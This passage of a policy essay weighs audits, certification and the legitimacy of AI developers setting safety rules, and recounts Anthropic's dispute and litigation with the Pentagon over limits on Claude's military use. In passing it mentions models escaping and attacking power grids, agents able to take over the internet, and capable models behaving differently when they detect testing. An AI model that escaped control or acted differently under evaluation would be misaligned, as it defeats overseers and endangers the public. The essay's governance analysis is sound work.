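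Penalties matter more for catastrophic risk than the model implies, because the victims may not be customers. Hugging Face, for example, could not punish OpenAI in July by canceling a subscription. A company may keep all its customers even if its models endanger other people, so lawmakers cannot rely on the market to penalize it.

### Illinois's audits and private certification

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The table applies the four conditions to these audits and to three other arrangements.

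| | Access | Independence | Competence | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Like an employee's, while Anthropic allows it | Takes no fee, but Anthropic chose it | Expert but small | Bad publicity |
| Illinois audits | Required by law | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Few experienced auditors exist | State enforcement |
| FRONTIER Act evaluators | Unredacted records, and staff on request | Licensed, but the developer chooses | The Commerce Department judges their methods | The department can suspend a model |
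| Voluntary certification | Whatever the applicant agrees to show | Depends on who funds the certifier | Depends on the tests | Loss of the certificate |

Developers cannot legally cancel the Illinois audits when they become inconvenient, which fixes the defect that worried Karpf most. But independent auditors can still be biased, as in Gujarat, where the auditors were also separate companies and still reported what their customers wanted. If developers choose and pay the Illinois auditors, the state should expect some of the same bias unless it sends a second team to repeat part of the work.

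The audits' timing is another weakness. The first Illinois audit will come after the six to twelve months in which Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could become able to take over the internet. Yearly audits also suit a slower technology, since METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed implies that a year now brings about as much progress as two years did before. Illinois could use 2027 to train auditors and decide how to assign them. But Congress could cancel the audits before they start, because both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state rules on outside evaluation.

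An audit also cannot be better than the standard it applies. If auditors had examined in November whether Anthropic followed its own policy after meeting the threshold for automated research, they could have confirmed that it did, because the policy did not require it to slow down. Even a perfect audit would not have removed the company's conflict of interest, because the company had written the rule that the auditors applied. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by having evaluators judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough, as well as whether the developers follow them.

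Revoking a lenient evaluator's license under the act may come too late to prevent a catastrophe, because the Commerce Department might discover the leniency only after a disaster. Random repeat tests, as in Gujarat, would find lenient evaluators sooner. The department could also assign evaluators itself and pay them from a fund that all large developers pay into. In June, Anthropic proposed assigning evaluators, so it would have little basis to object.

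Other proposals would leave certification to the market. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compare AI to economists' example of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones refuse to pay extra for good ones. A developer that spends heavily on safety similarly struggles to prove it. If it publishes its models' weaknesses, critics and plaintiffs can also use them against it, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids that risk. An independent certificate would let the safer company show that it is safer. In a survey of 56 venture capital investors cited in the paper, 73 percent thought that responsible AI companies were more likely to succeed financially, but only 27 percent felt they had the expertise to assess them.

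Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to look at what happens when people use an AI system, because laboratory tests miss much of this and capable models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. This would work well for a hospital's diagnostic system, which produces new successes and mistakes every week, but poorly for the risk that a model escapes and attacks power grids, because certifiers cannot wait for such attacks to happen. For those risks, certifiers would have to rely on the same uncertain predictions that METR and Anthropic already make.

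The developers that most need checking can also most easily ignore a voluntary certificate. xAI, which got a failing grade in the AI Safety Index, could decline to apply. Certification would have more force if large customers or governments refused to buy uncertified models. Nuclear insurers apply similar pressure by charging more for badly run plants. Even then, a developer could use its uncertified models internally, where automated research takes place.

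## Who has the right to make the rules

If audits and fines made every developer follow its safety rules fully, people could rely on the rules, but the developers would still have decided what the rules required. Whether they were entitled to decide is a question of legitimacy, which has two meanings. Sociologists call an institution legitimate when people widely believe it has the right to make rules. Philosophers call it legitimate when it actually has that right, which gives others a reason to follow its rules even when they would have chosen different ones. A king may be widely accepted without having any right to rule, and a water authority may have the right to ration water in a drought even though half the town resents it.

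### Whom the public trusts

Polls show that AI developers have little public acceptance. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59 percent had little or none. Sixty-two percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, of whom 55 percent had little or no confidence in companies and 53 percent had little or none in the government.

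Distrust of the government did not make people want less regulation. In the same survey, 58 percent of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent that it would go too far.

Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries in early 2025. In the median country, 55 percent of people trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. Americans were split, with 44 percent trusting theirs and 47 percent not. Across the 25 countries, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to do it, compared with 53 percent for the European Union. This is a problem for any rule that American companies and officials settle between themselves, because the risk extends to people in other countries.

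These questions concern responsible conduct and effective regulation, not who should write the rules. Someone may think Google is careful and still want Congress to decide. A July 2023 YouGov poll came closer to that question, finding that 82 percent of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. But the poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, campaigns for stricter rules. All three polls predate the escapes and warnings of 2026, which may have changed people's minds in either direction.

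### Consent, procedure and results

Philosophers have mostly defended the right to make rules on three grounds. One is consent. Members of a chess club must follow its rules because they joined. Hardly anyone joins a state this way, so defenders of democracy usually rely on representation instead, where citizens choose the people who make the laws and can dismiss them. Developers' staff and customers consent to some of their rules, but a catastrophe could also kill people who never use AI and haven't consented.

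Fair procedure can also justify a body's authority, even if nobody elects it, as with courts. A judge hears both sides, gives reasons and can be overruled on appeal. Rost (2026) draws two tests from this tradition in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Legitimacy requires a rule-maker to justify its decisions to the people bound by them, with reasons they can understand and could reasonably accept. Non-domination, an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, requires that those people can in practice challenge and override decisions that affect them.

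The third ground is good results. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate for people who would act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by using their own judgment. Pilots near a busy airport, for example, all want to avoid a collision, and they do this better by obeying the controller than by each choosing a path. This is the developers' strongest ground, because they may know more than anyone else about what makes a model safe.

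The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane combined these grounds in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). The paper is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for people in many countries but are not elected by them. Buchanan and Keohane thought it unreasonable to require full democracy of such bodies, but too lenient to require only the consent of governments. The table applies their criteria to a developer that sets safety rules for its industry.

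| Criterion | What it requires | How a developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Democratic governments accept the institution and keep accepting it | Some states require developers to write rules for themselves, but none appears to have let one write rules for its rivals |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persistently violate basic human rights | Passes, unless imposing a risk of catastrophe is itself a violation |
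| Comparative benefit | It does good that people could not otherwise get, and no clearly better alternative is within reach | Depends on what legislatures could achieve |
| Integrity | Its conduct matches its stated goals and procedures | Mixed, as Anthropic's June framework and weaker October bill show |
| Openness to scrutiny | Outsiders can get the information to judge it and can press it to change | Published risk reports help, but companies control what outsiders see |

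By this standard, critics cannot dismiss developers merely because nobody elected them. The developers' main weaknesses are that no democratic government has given them the job of setting rules and that outsiders cannot fully check their work. A company could become more open on its own, but it would still need a government's consent.

Rost assessed six arrangements for governing AI by asking six questions about each, including the two tests above, and rating the answers from "strong" to "failing". The arrangements ranged from software that advises judges on sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost described the voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six but included them because they are what governs the most capable systems. Across the six, legitimacy and non-domination were under strain more consistently than the ability to correct an AI system or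 an institution's ability to survive a shock.

Developers probably do better on Rost's legitimacy question than on non-domination, because they publish reasons for many of their decisions, although with redactions. But a person who thinks Anthropic has accepted too much risk has no institution to appeal to and no way to overrule the company.

Rost made all the ratings alone and offers the patterns as hypotheses. With only six cases, Rost cannot tell whether voluntary commitments are weak because advanced AI is hard to oversee or because companies designed them that way. A legislature could fix a weak design, but if advanced AI itself is hard to oversee, a public regulator will face the same difficulty.

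### The argument that developers judge their own cause

The case against developers as rule-makers goes further than pointing to a conflict of interest. It runs as follows:

1. Nobody should be the judge in their own cause.
2. A developer that sets safety rules for AI is judging its own cause.
3. The people exposed to the risk have not authorized developers to set those rules.
4. Rules that an interested party makes for others without their authorization have no authority over them, even if the rules are good.

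If all four are true, developers' safety rules do not bind anyone else.

The principle that people should not judge their own cause is very old, and one of its most famous cases involved experts. In the early 1600s the London College of Physicians fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practicing medicine without its license, and it kept half of such fines. In 1610 the judge Edward Coke ruled for Bonham because the college's officers could not be both judges and a party to the case. His objection applied even if the officers knew more about medicine than anyone else in London and were right about Bonham.

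In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule gives the best reply to the principle that no one should judge their own case. He points out that constitutions often break it. The US Congress sets its members' pay, and judges decide cases about judges' salaries. Sometimes every possible judge has an interest in the outcome, or the only impartial one is ignorant. These examples show that the principle is a presumption, not an absolute rule. But the presumption should be stronger against AI developers than against legislators, because voters can remove members of Congress who pay themselves too much, while the public cannot remove the managers of an AI company.

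AI executives would die in a catastrophe too, and a rule that helps Anthropic may hurt Google, so developers who set rules are not judging only their own cause. Governments are not impartial either, because they buy AI for their armies and want the growth and tax revenue it brings. But rival developers share an interest in rules that cost them little, and Karpf argues that every part of Amodei's plan for pacing AI would benefit Anthropic, which could revise the plan whenever it got in the way. A government with a bad motive at least has opponents who want to replace it and will tell voters about that motive.

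A different objection to the premise about authorization is that companies may do whatever the law does not forbid. Carmakers don't ask the public's permission to sell cars, even though cars kill bystanders. Legislatures that have heard the warnings about AI have let companies carry on. California went further by requiring large developers to write and follow safety frameworks, which looks like authorization.

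Permission to run a risk does not give a developer the authority to decide how much risk other people must accept. Carmakers do not set the speed limit or the penalties for drunk driving. California authorized developers to write rules only for their own conduct, and only within the state's jurisdiction. A family in Nairobi is also exposed to the risk of a model escaping, but had no vote in California. No national legislature can fully solve that problem, which is one reason for treaties.

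One objection to the claim that good rules can lack authority is that only developers have the necessary knowledge. Suppose an expert firm correctly calculates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people, and that the drugs it helps discover will save 50 lives a year. The expected loss is 10 lives a year, for an average net gain of 40. Someone who cares only about the average will release the model. Someone else may think that a single disaster on that scale would do harm beyond the deaths themselves, or may object that the people saved are patients in rich countries while the people at risk live everywhere. Both accept the firm's numbers, but the firm's expertise cannot settle their disagreement because they disagree about what people owe each other.

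The other objection is that no adequate public rule exists, so somebody has to act. If a house is burning and the town has no fire brigade, a neighbor with a hose may order people out of the street. This is a good defense for a developer that imposes strict safeguards on itself and urges others to copy them while Congress does nothing. It holds only until adequate public rules exist, and a developer that weakens or delays such rules can hardly use it. The gap in public rules may also be smaller than developers suggest. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be much more aggressive in enforcing existing rules and holding companies liable.

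The argument therefore justifies a strong presumption against developers making rules for others. A temporary emergency can overcome that presumption, but knowing more than others is not enough on its own.

### A firm that is right about every safeguard

The role of expertise is easier to judge if the expert never makes a mistake. Suppose a developer called Tarn sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe, knows more than anyone else, and is right about every safeguard. Tarn has found that 60 days of outside testing before release would prevent most accidents.

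Tarn also owns the data centers that its competitors rent. It could make the world safer by canceling the lease of any company that tests for less than 60 days. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being correct does not make an expert the boss. Tarn's competitors should test for 60 days because testing works, not because Tarn told them to.

The difference would matter if Tarn changed the number to 120. A competitor under Tarn's authority would have to obey, but one that had followed the evidence could ask to see new evidence. The difference matters even more in real life, because nobody can know in advance that a firm will be right about every safeguard.

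Competitors could instead agree to the 60 days, if antitrust law allowed it. Tarn could then hold them to the agreement, but it could not bind a company that had refused to sign.

Tarn may advise a legislature, and it should, given what it knows. It may even draft a bill, because the legislators' vote gives the text its authority. But the vote does this only if legislators can reject the draft, know who wrote it and hear from its critics. Anthropic's draft bill became public only because somebody leaked it, so critics could not respond to it until October.

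Tarn doesn't need anyone's permission to set rules for itself, and it can test its own models for 60 days or much longer. But a rule about its products also limits what its customers can do with them. A bakery that rejects those terms can buy another company's model. The case is harder when the customer is an elected government that says it needs the product to defend the country.

### Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon

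American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms, which neither side disputes. Anthropic let the military do things it forbade ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI systems kill without a person deciding. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce them by technical means. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million with these limits in place.

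That fall the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.

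Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

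Anthropic defended the two limits differently. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can legally buy records of where people's phones have been, and an AI system could combine millions of them into an account of everyone's movements. Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

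The government's case was about who decides. Trump wrote that the decision belonged to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and he feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the executive's questioning to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

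Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) put the democratic argument best. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that the company cannot become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who set the terms of war should answer to voters.

### Two courts and two answers

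Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| The law's test | Whether an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Whether any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
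| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Struck down one designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Left the other designation in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but could not punish a critic, and she found much in its behavior that did not fit a real fear of sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying they were "very close". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

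The majority in Washington held that the motive did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not turn Claude off, but it shaped the model's behavior each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deception, not "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

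On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the court does not appear to have answered the petition since. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

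A victory may come too late to restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work.

### Refusing and ruling

The courts interpreted procurement laws and the Constitution, but they did not decide whether a company should be able to set limits on military AI.

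Anthropic has the better case on that question, because it mostly refused to sell something and did not try to govern others. Its limits applied to its own product, and the Pentagon had accepted them in 2025. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. At the appeals hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that didn't trust the model could stop buying it (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). A company doesn't need democratic authority to turn down a contract. Hegseth's order, by contrast, restricted whom thousands of private companies could trade with, and Lin found that no law allowed it.

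Thayer's objection is stronger if Michael's account of the December meeting is right. In that case the exceptions came close to a veto, since an executive would have decided in the middle of an emergency and without a published rule. The military can plan much more easily around a fixed limit that it knows about before it signs. The objection would also be stronger if every frontier developer adopted the same two limits. The Pentagon would then have no frontier developer to turn to without those limits, and a few companies would have made military policy for the country. The policy might be good, but all four premises would still apply to those companies.

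The government's claim to speak for the voters also has limits. Hegseth answers to an elected president, but Congress writes the law on surveillance, and the people under surveillance would be the voters. "All lawful uses" is a reasonable demand when the law has kept up with the technology, but Amodei argued that it had not. Congress could settle the matter by writing the two limits into law or by rejecting them after a public debate, and either decision would have an authority that Anthropic's contract and Hegseth's deadline lacked.

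### Private rule-makers with public authority

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal, had proposed a way to give private rule-makers public authority. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the government would license several private bodies to certify developers. Each body would set its own standards and check whether developers met a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort liability, the duty to compensate people they have wronged, when a customer misuses their models.

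Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough. Private bodies could compete and try different methods, with the government overseeing them to prevent a race to the bottom. These bodies could also pass safety information between developers that antitrust law might stop the companies from sharing directly. He proposes that they oversee whole companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and a rule written for today's frontier models would soon cover small firms.

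The proposal answers much of the objection that developers would be judging their own cause. The certifier, rather than the developer, would write the standards, and a legislature would have authorized the certifier and could revoke its license. The remaining weakness is that certifiers competing for developers' business may compete to be lenient, a problem also seen with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

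Consent is a harder problem, because developers would choose to join but the people who lost the right to sue them would not. Suppose customers misuse AI models to defraud 1,000 people a year, and under present law 200 of the victims would win compensation from a developer while 800 would bear their own losses. Under Ball's proposal, none of the victims could recover from a certified developer. If certification halved the number of victims, 500 people would bear their own losses, fewer than before. If it cut the number by only a tenth, 900 would, and the public would be worse off.

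More generally, if a share *s* of victims would have won compensation and certification prevents a share *r* of the frauds, certification leaves fewer people with losses only if *r* is greater than *s*. Nobody yet knows either number for AI. A legislature could still decide that the exchange is worthwhile, and its vote would give the arrangement more authority than any developer's own framework. It could also require certified developers to pay into a compensation fund, so that victims would not have to give up their claims for an uncertain safety benefit.
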